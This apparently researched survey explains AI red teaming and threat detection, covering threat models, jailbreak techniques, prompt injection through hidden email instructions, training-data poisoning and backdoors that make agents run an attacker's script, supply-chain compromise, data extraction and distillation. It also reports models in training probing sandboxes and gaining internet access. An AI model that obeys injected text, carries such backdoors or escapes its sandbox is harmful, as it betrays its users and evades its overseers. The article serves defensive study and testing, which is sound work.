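# AI red teaming and misuse detection, from training to deployment

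## What AI red teaming and threat detection are

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by attacking it as a chosen adversary would, to find its failures before that adversary does. A tester might play a scammer who wants a chatbot to write fraudulent messages, or a thief who wants the private files that an AI assistant can open. Threat detection is the search for real misuse of, or attacks on, a deployed system. For example, the company that runs a chatbot might search its traffic for people trying to use it for fraud. Both practices came to AI from computer security, and interest in them grew quickly after large language models (the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT) reached the general public at the end of 2022.

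A red team picks its own attacks, so it can try something no user has tried, on a model no user has touched, and it knows exactly what it did. But it finds only the problems it thinks to look for, and testers in a hurry tend to focus on the ones that are easy to find. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviews six exercises, most of them run by AI companies. Some testers on a time limit kept returning to one risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there, and left other risks alone.

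A detection team sees what real users do instead of choosing the attacks itself. This shows it things that nobody on the red team imagined, and which of the imagined attacks people actually try. But it can't detect an attack until someone tries it, and it can't monitor a copy of a model that someone runs on their own computer. It also relies on tools to separate bad traffic from good, so an attack that looks ordinary can pass without triggering an alert.

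OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The failures were unwanted actions by the model rather than attacks by its users, so the case is not strictly threat detection, but there is no obvious reason to expect human attackers to be more predictable.

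The name "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US military formally used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, according to Feffer and colleagues. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators to play attackers against classified computer systems, and in the 1990s "tiger teams" of hired experts did similar work for other organisations. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security holes and for ways to fool older machine-learning models, according to *Lessons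 From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Less than a year after ChatGPT came out, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever.

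People in the field don't agree on a definition of AI red teaming. A 2023 White House executive order called it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and mentioned adversarial methods only as the usual approach. Feffer and colleagues find this vague because it leaves open which flaws testers should look for, who should take part, and what anyone should do with the findings. Majumdar and colleagues want a broader definition, in which red teaming is a habit of critical thinking that can question whether a project needs AI at all. Microsoft's red team also plays ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, such as a person in distress who turns to a chatbot for advice. Under the narrower definition used here, playing ordinary users is a different kind of safety testing, though it is worth doing.

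### Threat models

A red-team exercise differs from casual testing of a chatbot mainly in having a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and resources they have. Bullwinkel and colleagues break each attack into the system under test, the actor the team imitates, the techniques, the weakness those techniques exploit and the impact on the victim. They recommend starting from the impact and working backwards, because a team that starts from its favourite techniques may produce findings that don't matter.

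Their worked example is an AI assistant that summarises a user's email. The actor is a scammer who sends the user a message containing hidden instructions for the assistant, a technique security researchers call prompt injection. It exploits a weakness of language models, which have trouble telling instructions they should follow from text they should only process. If the attack works, the summary contains a malicious link, and a user who clicks on it may lose data or install malware. Because the scammer has no account with the assistant and never types to it directly, a red team that tested only what the account holder can type would miss the attack.

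Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put the idea into mathematical form for jailbreaks, which are inputs by a user that get a model to do what its protections should prevent. Their threat model is a triple, M = (s, D, C):

- s is the success criterion. It takes a harmful request and the system's response, and returns 1 if the response really is the behaviour that the testers are worried about and 0 if it isn't.
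- D is a probability distribution over harmful requests, in other words which goals the attackers have and how often each comes up.
- C stands for the conditions, such as the attackers' resources, their information and the constraints on them.

Changing any one of the three changes what is being tested. If D is mostly requests for insults, we learn little about attackers who want malware. In practice nobody has s or D itself, so testers use a person or a program as the judge in place of s, and a sample of prompts in place of D.

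*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that most red teaming of generative AI concentrates on prompt-based jailbreaks and includes little threat modelling.

### Models, systems and stages

The model is the trained network, which a tester can usually reach through a direct connection to the company's servers. The system is the model plus everything around it, including the application, its input filters, the databases and tools the model can use, and the machines they run on. By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, including both models and systems, and several of its cases show why the difference matters.

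In one of them, the team examined a service that used generative AI to process video and found an outdated video-handling component. An attacker with a specially made file could potentially have used it to reach the service's internal resources. The flaw was outside the AI model, so prompting the model would not have revealed it. Testing only the model can also overstate a risk, because a jailbreak that works on the bare model may fail against a product whose filter catches it. The potential harm also depends on how the model is used. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model could help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and that the second use has far more room for harm. The difference between testing a model and testing the whole system is greater for agents, which are models run in a loop with tools, so that they act as well as answer. Majumdar and colleagues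 complain that most AI red teaming nonetheless tests only the model.

A system can also be tested at different stages of its life. The ones that matter for the rest of this subject are data collection, training, testing before release, release, and operation. Majumdar and colleagues count seven stages, from inception and design to maintenance and retirement. In the first two there is nothing to attack, so the red team debates how someone might abuse the system and whether anybody will be able to monitor it. Raising the question of monitoring takes little effort at the design stage and much more once the product has shipped.

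OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review required before a model advances to the next. During research, the company trains and tests its models in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments with no live internet access. It also red-teams the sandboxes, treating the AI itself as the adversary rather than a human attacker. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape the security boundaries or contact agents from which they should be isolated.

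Two incidents gave OpenAI reason for the precaution. The company says a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, showed why it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. Then on 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured address look-up service, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

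At the second stage, OpenAI's employees use the model for practical work, and it may get access to the internet, the company's chat system, its code and its internal infrastructure. The model can no longer be fully isolated, so OpenAI relies more on its trained behaviour, on controls in the surrounding system and on live monitoring, for instance for sensitive data being sent to an unauthorised destination. At the third stage, outside people and organisations get access to the model. All this is the company's description of its own controls, but it does show that monitoring can begin before public release. OpenAI says it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

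### Where red teaming stops

Red teaming is easily confused with benchmarks and capability evaluations. A benchmark gives every model the same inputs and scores the outputs in the same way, which makes models easy to compare, but it can only test for harms that its writers already knew about. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while red teaming a safeguard tests whether an attacker can access that capability despite the protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates the two, where the company first decides whether a model has reached its "High" capability threshold and then separately decides whether the risks are low enough to deploy it.

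The closest practice in computer security is the penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a particular computer system. Red teaming in that field came to cover more, including physical entry, deception of staff and whether the defenders notice the attack. An audit assesses an organisation's practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, discusses third-party assessments of AI companies. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from the older literature against treating a red team as an audit, because people may then share less about possible vulnerabilities. A bug bounty is a way of paying for tests, in which a company offers money to outsiders who report flaws. Their work may be red teaming, but the company has little control over who takes part or what they try.

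Four cases put some pressure on the definition.

A program that sends a fixed list of harmful prompts to a model and counts the refusals is a benchmark, even if a red team wrote the prompts. Nobody has chosen an adversary, and the prompts don't change when the model refuses. If the program rewrites its prompts in response to the refusals, as an attacker would, it is doing red teaming, even if no human is operating it.

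An expert who measures how much a model knows about dangerous chemistry is running a capability evaluation. Companies sometimes give such experts a version without the usual guardrails, so there are no protections to get past. The same expert would be red teaming if she took the public version, pretended to be a novice with bad intentions and tried to persuade it to answer requests it would normally refuse.

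The hobbyist who posts a jailbreak on a forum is a harder case, but probably isn't red teaming under the definition used here. The hobbyist has found a real failure, but a public post reveals it to adversaries at the same time as the developer. *Reality Check* (2025) describes public red teaming as done by members of the public under controlled or "challenge" conditions, which a forum doesn't have. Some practitioners use the term more broadly. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets, and some of them counted users' own jailbreaks as red teaming "in the wild". For the company, the post and the copycats who follow it fall under threat detection.

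Finally, suppose an analyst searches a deployed system's logs for new kinds of attack. This is threat detection, even if it takes ingenuity, because the users chose the attacks. If she then varies one of those attacks and tries the variants on a test version of the system, she is red teaming. Good teams presumably move from one to the other routinely.

Researchers disagree about whether running a fixed list of prompts counts as red teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues state flatly that red teaming is not safety benchmarking, because benchmarks measure harms that people already understand and red teams can discover new ones. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), who work for the security company Dreadnode, also treat standard evaluation suites as measurement in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts fixed benchmarks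 among red-team evaluations and analyses them together with adaptive attacks. Kaur argues that a test's weight depends on how differently it would turn out for a safe system and an unsafe one, a criterion that applies to a list of prompts as much as to a human attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues use "red teaming" for the whole family of methods, and observe that people increasingly want numbers from it where they used to want descriptions of weaknesses.

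Practitioners also define red teaming differently. Of the 22 interviewed, 20 described it as an open-ended search through possible prompts and two as classification against harm labels fixed in advance. Most were PhD students and all had a computer-science background, so the split may not hold elsewhere. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) attributes the disagreement to the field's lack of a coherent theoretical foundation. The distinction helps anyone reading a result, because a model refusing everything on a fixed list is different evidence from three people trying for a month to break it and failing. Kaur is right, though, that both kinds of test can be judged on the same scale.

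### Safeguards and how to score them

A safeguard is anything that makes harmful use harder, such as training a model to refuse or banning an account. Many safeguards rely on a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. A classifier that reads a system's traffic and flags suspected harm is one kind of monitor. Two measures of a monitor's performance are recall, the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags.

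Suppose an email assistant handles 10,010 conversations in a day. In 10 of them the user is attempting fraud, and the other 10,000 are harmless. The classifier flags 8 of the 10 and 100 of the 10,000, so its recall is 8/10, or 80%, and its false positive rate is 100/10,000, or 1%. Only 8 of the 108 conversations in the analyst's queue (about 7%) are fraud, because there are so many more harmless conversations that even a 1% false positive rate produces most of the flags.

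The example assumes that somebody knows there were 10 frauds, but in live traffic nobody knows the total. The two frauds that the classifier missed are mixed in with 9,900 harmless conversations that it also didn't flag, and the company will never count them unless someone reads those conversations. A red team can send in 50 fraud attempts of its own, see how many the classifier flags, and calculate the recall for those 50. Only live traffic can show whether real fraudsters write the way the red team does.

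## Attacks on AI systems and the stage at which each is tested

An attack on an AI system can start long before anyone types a prompt, such as when someone edits a web page that a developer later collects as training data. The damage may not appear until much later, so a red team needs to know both when an attack happens and when a test can first find it.

Two public catalogues sort attacks on AI systems. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, compiled one for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. They classify an attack by the stage at which it happens, the attacker's goal, and the attacker's access and knowledge. The attacker may want to make the system unavailable to other people, make it produce wrong or hostile output, get private information out of it, or use it for something its owner forbids.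 For generative AI, they distinguish four kinds of access:

- Training data control: the attacker can add or change some of the material that the model learns from.
- Model control: the attacker can alter the model itself, for example because its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) are public.
- Resource control: the attacker can change documents, web pages or messages that the model will read while it works.
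- Query access: the attacker can send prompts to the model, as any customer can.

The other catalogue, ATLAS, comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It groups attack techniques under tactics, which are the steps of an attacker's operation, such as gaining initial access or evading defences.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a hacking group that told Gemini, Google's model, to act as a senior security auditor so that it would help find flaws in router software. In NIST's terms, this is a direct prompting attack (NISTAML.018), because the group had query access, attacked at the deployment stage and aimed at misuse. Google's analysts classify the same behaviour in ATLAS as "LLM Jailbreak" (AML.T0054), under the defence evasion tactic. A tester can use the NIST entry to see what access to start from. The ATLAS entry is more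 useful to an investigator reconstructing a longer break-in that included the jailbreak as one step.

Most of the attacks below happen while a system is running, but the earliest useful test comes at a different point for each.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | When it happens | When a test can first find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Some training documents | Data collection or training | At collection, by inspecting the data; after training, by testing the model |
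| Compromised component | A model or software package | Whenever a developer installs or updates it | On arrival |
| Jailbreak | Their own prompts | Operation | After safety training |
| Prompt injection | Content the model reads | Operation | Once the model has tools and outside content |
| Training-data extraction | Their own prompts | Operation | After training, ideally with markers planted beforehand |
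| Distillation | A very large number of prompts | Operation | Once the service has query limits and monitoring |

### Data poisoning and backdoors

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection taken largely from the public web. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in that collection, or in the smaller datasets used in later training, so that the finished model misbehaves. Some attackers only want to make the model worse. A backdoor is more worrying because the model behaves normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears in its input. The trigger might stop the model from refusing requests, or make it summarise a document wrongly.

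An attacker can poison training data without any contact with the developer. Publishers of training datasets may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pages, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace what is on them. The poisoned text is difficult to filter out because there is so much data. One estimate they cite is that a model with 520 billion parameters (weights) may need 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text.

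Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models are safer because they train on more data, and 0.1% of 11 trillion tokens is 11 billion, far more than most attackers could plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times with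 different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when it saw the trigger. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. To score the attack, the researchers ran 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the outputs. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

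The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with increases above 200, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

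The same pattern appeared with a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German. It also appeared in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

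Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but this may not work for larger models or other backdoors. They chose the gibberish backdoor because they could measure it during pretraining. They didn't test whether backdoors survive the later training that real products go through. In the English-to-German experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor's effect.

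A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a much more dangerous backdoor would survive later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was designed to make the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which can appear in the user's own request.

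At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, using the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document, the file-path trigger worked on 92.7% of test prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. The rare-character trigger worked on only 10.5% even for the largest model. A prompt counts as a success if the agent issues the command in at least one of 32 tries, so these figures overstate how often a single try would succeed.

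Hu and colleagues also used 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), far more than the roughly 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When they cut the share to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, the largest model still issued the command on some prompts. But all three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of documents needed for this kind of backdoor stays constant as datasets grow.

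The attack rarely worked right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the agent operates, but after the first round of clean fine-tuning its success rate on the largest model was 92%. A team that tested only the pretrained model would have missed most of the problem. Ordinary capability tests would not have revealed it at all, because the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored nearly the same as the clean one on standard benchmarks after pretraining, averaging 58.5% compared with 58.3%.

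It therefore makes sense to test for poisoning both during data collection and after training. During collection, a developer can filter the documents and check whether any downloaded pages have changed by comparing them with digital fingerprints from the dataset's publisher. After training, testers can search for triggers or examine the model's internals for signs of a backdoor, but they don't know which string they are looking for. A developer could also rehearse the attack by planting a harmless backdoor in a small training run and seeing whether the people who inspect the data and the model can find it without being told the trigger. Souly and colleagues note that defenders have one advantage, because the attacker has to commit first and the developer can inspect everything afterwards.

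### Compromised models and software

Most developers build AI systems partly from other people's components, such as pretrained models, free software packages and plug-ins. An attacker who can publish a malicious component or tamper with an existing one can reach everyone who uses it. The attack works because developers install many of these components on trust, and nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code.

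A tampered model may carry a backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such backdoors survived fine-tuning by the next user and additional safety training. Tampered software can do damage without changing the model. In late March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several popular software projects, including LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to models from different providers. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the attackers got in through tampered packages and malicious code contributions, and added a program that stole credentials such as cloud access keys. They then made money from the credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs.

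Google's analysts classify this case in ATLAS as "AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software" (AML.T0010.001). It fits less well into NIST's catalogue, which covers only supply-chain attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. Stealing an access key doesn't do that, so a red team that planned only from that catalogue could overlook this kind of attack.

Attackers can target AI agents through their add-ons. In early 2026, Google's analysts saw malicious packages posing as "skills", the add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer. The packages contained hidden routines that ran unauthorised commands. OpenClaw's marketplace now scans every skill and then approves it, attaches a warning or blocks it.

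The same analysts say that attackers had made no breakthrough in bypassing the core security of the most advanced models and instead attacked the software around them. Google sells such a model, so it isn't neutral, but the incidents it describes fit the claim.

A test can find a tampered component as soon as it arrives, before the rest of the system exists, but the test must be repeated with every update. Most of this testing is routine security work, such as scanning code and checking where a file came from. A red team can go further by assuming the component is hostile. For example, it could install a mock malicious package in a test copy of the system, then check which credentials the package can reach and whether anyone notices.

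### Jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who usually wants help with something harmful and needs only query access. Vassilev and colleagues describe two weaknesses that manual jailbreaks exploit, and both come from how developers train models.

The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests, so an attacker looks for prompts that make these goals conflict. Two familiar examples are asking the model to play a character without scruples and telling it not to use its usual refusal phrases.

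The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model learns many languages, codes and writing styles from its pretraining data, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. If an attacker translates a harmful request into a less common language or writes it in a simple cipher, the model may interpret the request correctly but fail to refuse it.

Attackers can automate the search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. One method uses an algorithm to find strings of text that make the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request. This is easiest on a model with public weights, because the attacker can calculate how each change to the string affects the output. Some strings found this way also work on closed models. Another method uses one model to generate attacks on the target model and a third program to judge the target's answers. An attack may also extend over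 a conversation, starting with harmless questions and gradually leading up to the harmful one.

Jailbreaks get around a model's refusals, so testing for them makes sense only after safety training has taught the model to refuse. The tester picks requests that the model refuses, rewrites them in response to each refusal, and has a judge decide whether any answer gives real help. The team should repeat the test on the finished product, including its filters. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such evaluations can underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck will achieve, and that the results can change when someone invents a new attack. Adaptive attacks, which their designers adjust to the particular safeguard, reduce the underestimation.

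If a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers also gain control of the model and can fine-tune it to stop refusing, without needing a jailbreak prompt. Testing with jailbreak prompts is then a poor guide to how well the safeguards will hold.

### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in content that a model reads. The attack requires resource control, which may mean no more than being able to send an email or edit a web page. Language models have trouble telling instructions from data because both arrive as one stretch of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text typed into a form as a command.

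In a prompt injection attack, hidden text can stop a chatbot from using its search tool, make it recommend a fraudulent product, or make it send private files to an outside address. An injected email could also spread by itself if it makes an assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. According to MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, an injection can also give the attacker a foothold for further steps in an attack. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) mentions EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A crafted email could make the assistant retrieve confidential company information and leak it.

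Zhu and Yang also set out formally what a test of an agent involves. There is a harmless user task u, an attacker's objective z and a piece of planted content x. The user might ask the agent to pay a bill (u), while the attacker wants it to transfer as much money as possible to another account (z), and hides instructions to that effect in the bill (x). The agent then produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of everything it observes and does:

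τ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T)

Each o is an observation, such as the text of the bill, and each a is an action, such as a transfer. The attack succeeds if the trajectory completes z. The attacker gets one chance to place x and can't change u or step in once the agent has started.

This test needs an assembled system, because a model without tools cannot read an inbox or transfer money. The red team has to wait until the developer has connected the tools, or build a simulation of them. AgentDojo, the benchmark that Zhu and Yang used, simulates banking, workplace chat, travel planning and similar work. Adding a tool or a source of documents later is a reason to test again. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes an agent competition in which the public took part in this kind of testing.

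Zhu and Yang tested whether a red team could learn from its failed attacks. A failed attack may still get the agent through most of the steps towards the harmful action, for example by getting it to look up the attacker's account but not make the transfer. Their program measures how far the agent got and uses this to write better injections. In the workplace-chat tasks it succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the strongest automatic baseline. A moderate success rate in an injection test may therefore partly reflect a mediocre attacker.

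They also built a defence that watches for the harmful paths found in red teaming, and it cut the success rate of their own attack to 0.0%. The defence learned from those attacks, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who tries to avoid it. Zhu and Yang also warn that a weak agent can look safe simply because it cannot carry out the attacker's instructions, and they recommend measuring how well the agent does its ordinary work as well as how well it resists attack.

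### An email with hidden instructions

In one of Zhu and Yang's examples, an employee asks an assistant to summarise her emails and schedule meetings. One message contains a hidden instruction to forward all future emails to an outside address, and the assistant may follow it. This looks a lot like a jailbreak, because someone wrote manipulative text and the model then did something it shouldn't have.

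This attack differs from a jailbreak, which the user carries out, because this user typed an ordinary request. The assistant's safeguards also don't generally forbid forwarding emails, which is part of its job and would have been right if the employee had asked. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps little, because the only thing wrong with the request to forward the emails is who made it.

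It isn't misuse by the user either, since the employee is the victim. The logs will show the assistant forwarding mail from her account. An analyst who sees only those actions might conclude that she is leaking company documents and ban her, while the outsider goes on to send the same message to her colleagues. To work out what happened, the analyst needs to see what the assistant read just before it acted.

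In NIST's catalogue, the case is an indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), which the attacker carries out through resource control during deployment, and the forwarded mail is a privacy compromise of a connected resource (NISTAML.039). In MITRE's ATLAS, it falls under *Indirect* (AML.T0051.001), which covers malicious prompts that reach the model through a separate data channel and mentions attacks on an unwitting user.

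Both catalogues also use "prompt injection" for attacks by the user. MITRE's *Direct* category includes a user who injects prompts to make the model generate harmful content, which is a jailbreak in this report's terms. Before comparing two published injection rates, it therefore helps to check whether the testers were acting as the user or as someone else.

If the hidden text uses a jailbreak trick such as role-play to override the assistant's instructions, the attack is still prompt injection, because an outsider is acting through someone else's mail. But if the employee emails the hidden text to herself to make the assistant do something it refuses when she asks directly, she is the attacker, and the email is a way to deliver a jailbreak.

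### Extraction of private training data

Models sometimes memorise passages of their training data word for word, including email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so an attacker who supplies the beginning of a memorised passage may get the rest. The attacker needs only query access, though access to fine-tuning increases the risk. Vassilev and colleagues report that extraction works better the more the attacker already knows, and that larger models are more prone to it. In one case, researchers recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by giving the model a single sentence to continue.

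Testers can find it hard to tell whether such an attack has worked, because the model may attach a real address to the wrong person or make up something plausible. A good test therefore starts before training, when the developer plants canaries, which are artificial records that are easy to recognise, such as an invented name with an invented number. After training, testers try to extract the canaries and compare the output with the records that were planted. If the model was trained without canaries, testers can fall back on membership inference, which estimates whether a given text was in the training data.

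Differential privacy protects against extraction in principle by guaranteeing a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single training record from the finished model. Strong guarantees make models less accurate, so developers often settle for weak ones. Canaries are a way to measure how much protection remains.

A model can also leak text from its current input, such as a company's confidential instructions to its chatbot. This doesn't depend on memorisation, and a red team can test for it on the finished product by asking for the text. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60% of such instructions for some combinations of model and dataset.

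### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Companies do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. In a distillation attack, somebody queries a provider's model on a massive scale, against the provider's terms, and trains their own model on the answers. The aim is to get similar abilities without paying for the research behind them. The attacker needs only query access, because the good answers that the provider sells are also good training data.

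The entry in NIST's catalogue closest to distillation is model extraction (NISTAML.031), in which the attacker tries to learn a model's internal structure and weights from its answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that an exact copy is impossible, and that even a copy with equivalent behaviour is computationally infeasible in general. Researchers have nonetheless recovered some hidden details of commercial language models, including the size of an internal layer. These limits on copying give providers little protection against distillation, because a competitor only needs a model that is good enough to use or sell.

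A single query in a distillation attack can look just like a customer's question, so testing the model prompt by prompt won't find anything. The red team has to test the whole service, once the provider has put query limits and monitoring in place. It could open a number of accounts, collect answers in bulk and see how far it gets before something stops it. Vassilev and colleagues caution that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. Such a test can probably show a provider only how expensive the attack would be. Providers need threat detection to find out whether anyone is attempting one, and they have found such campaigns.

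## How a red-team exercise is planned and run

After choosing an attack and the stage at which to test for it, the team must decide who the attacker is, what would count as a failure and how much of the system the testers may see. The testers then carry out the attack. Afterwards, the team judges the results, ranks the failures by severity and tests again once the developer has made repairs.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the American company Scale AI tests whether a model will help users attack computer systems. Scale sells such testing to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, so it gains from persuading readers that the work is necessary and hard. Its scoring rules are still a useful example because they are specific enough for readers to dispute.

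### From scope to retest

Planning starts with the threat model. In Scale's exercise, the attacker is a user who wants to break into other people's computers, but defenders ask for much the same help. For example, a port scanner finds open entry points on a network, which a security team can then close or a criminal can use to get in. Oathout and colleagues say that the people who ask AI models for this kind of help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. A model that refused them all would fail most of its users, while the criminals moved to a more permissive model. The exercise therefore has to test for wrongful refusals as well as dangerous answers.

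Some threat models come from people who deal with the crime itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with law enforcement and policy experts on tests for romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. It compared the models' answers with what a person could find through a web search, since information anyone can look up adds little danger. The models it tested gave minimal practical help with these crimes, but open-weight models gave substantially more after fine-tuning had removed their safeguards.

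Next, the team writes down what it will test and what counts as a violation. Scale's list covers eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Its graders then score the request and the response separately. They score the request first, from the prompt alone, because a harmless response tends to make the prompt look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. They score the response by how much closer it brought the user to doing harm, measured by what the user would still have to supply. For example, working code brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user only has to choose a target and doesn't have to write the code as well.

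Scale's graders also score each conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that together make a working tool count as providing it. They ignore cover stories, so a user who claims to be a penetration tester gets the same score as anyone else making the same request. This disadvantages real penetration testers, but it is probably unavoidable when the model can't verify the claim.

The developer also has to decide how much access to give the testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers prototypes of its safeguards before release, along with several versions of its models, from unprotected to fully protected. If testers have only the protected version and it refuses, they can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the model couldn't have answered anyway.

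Testers also have limited time. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's documentation for its GPT-5 model described more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 outside testers. That averages roughly 12 hours each, and a determined criminal could spend longer on a single goal.

In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts, each sent as a single message with no follow-up. A language model judged the replies and counted a violation when a reply was offensive in orientation and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, a model with public weights, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

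A yes-or-no verdict from a program is much coarser than the scheme in which graders score the request and the response separately. The percentages also don't measure wrongful refusals. A model that refused all 1,849 prompts would have scored a perfect 0%, though by Scale's own reasoning it might be useless to most people who ask about security. Oathout and colleagues advise testing a model the way attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code, and a set of single messages doesn't do that.

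Language models often act as judges because a large exercise produces more text than people can read. Anthropic has its own models grade its safety tests before a release and adds human review, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*. Business Standard reports that Anthropic warns an AI judge may overlook harmful information or favour longer replies or models from its own developer. For instance, it may pass a reply that contains harmful information because the reply also includes a warning.

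After judging the replies, the team rates how serious each failure is so that the developer knows what to fix first. Scale combines its scores for the request and the response into a rating of critical, high or medium. When a request is more harmful, a less harmful response is enough to count as a failure. Describing a method is a failure if the user names a victim, and even a reply to a defensive question can fail if it includes working attack code. The same working scanner is rated medium if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if the user named a target. A careful criminal wouldn't name the target, so the rating partly reflects how openly the tester asked.

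The developer then fixes the problems the team found, and the team tests again. A fix might be more refusal training, a new filter, or narrower permissions for one tool. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes this as a cycle of testing and fixing that informs the decision whether to release a model.

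A good retest repeats the original attacks and adds new ones, because a fix tailored to the old attacks may not stop others. It also includes harmless requests, to catch a fix that makes the model refuse everything. Scale, for example, writes four versions of a topic with different levels of risk and checks that the model is more cautious when the risk is higher.

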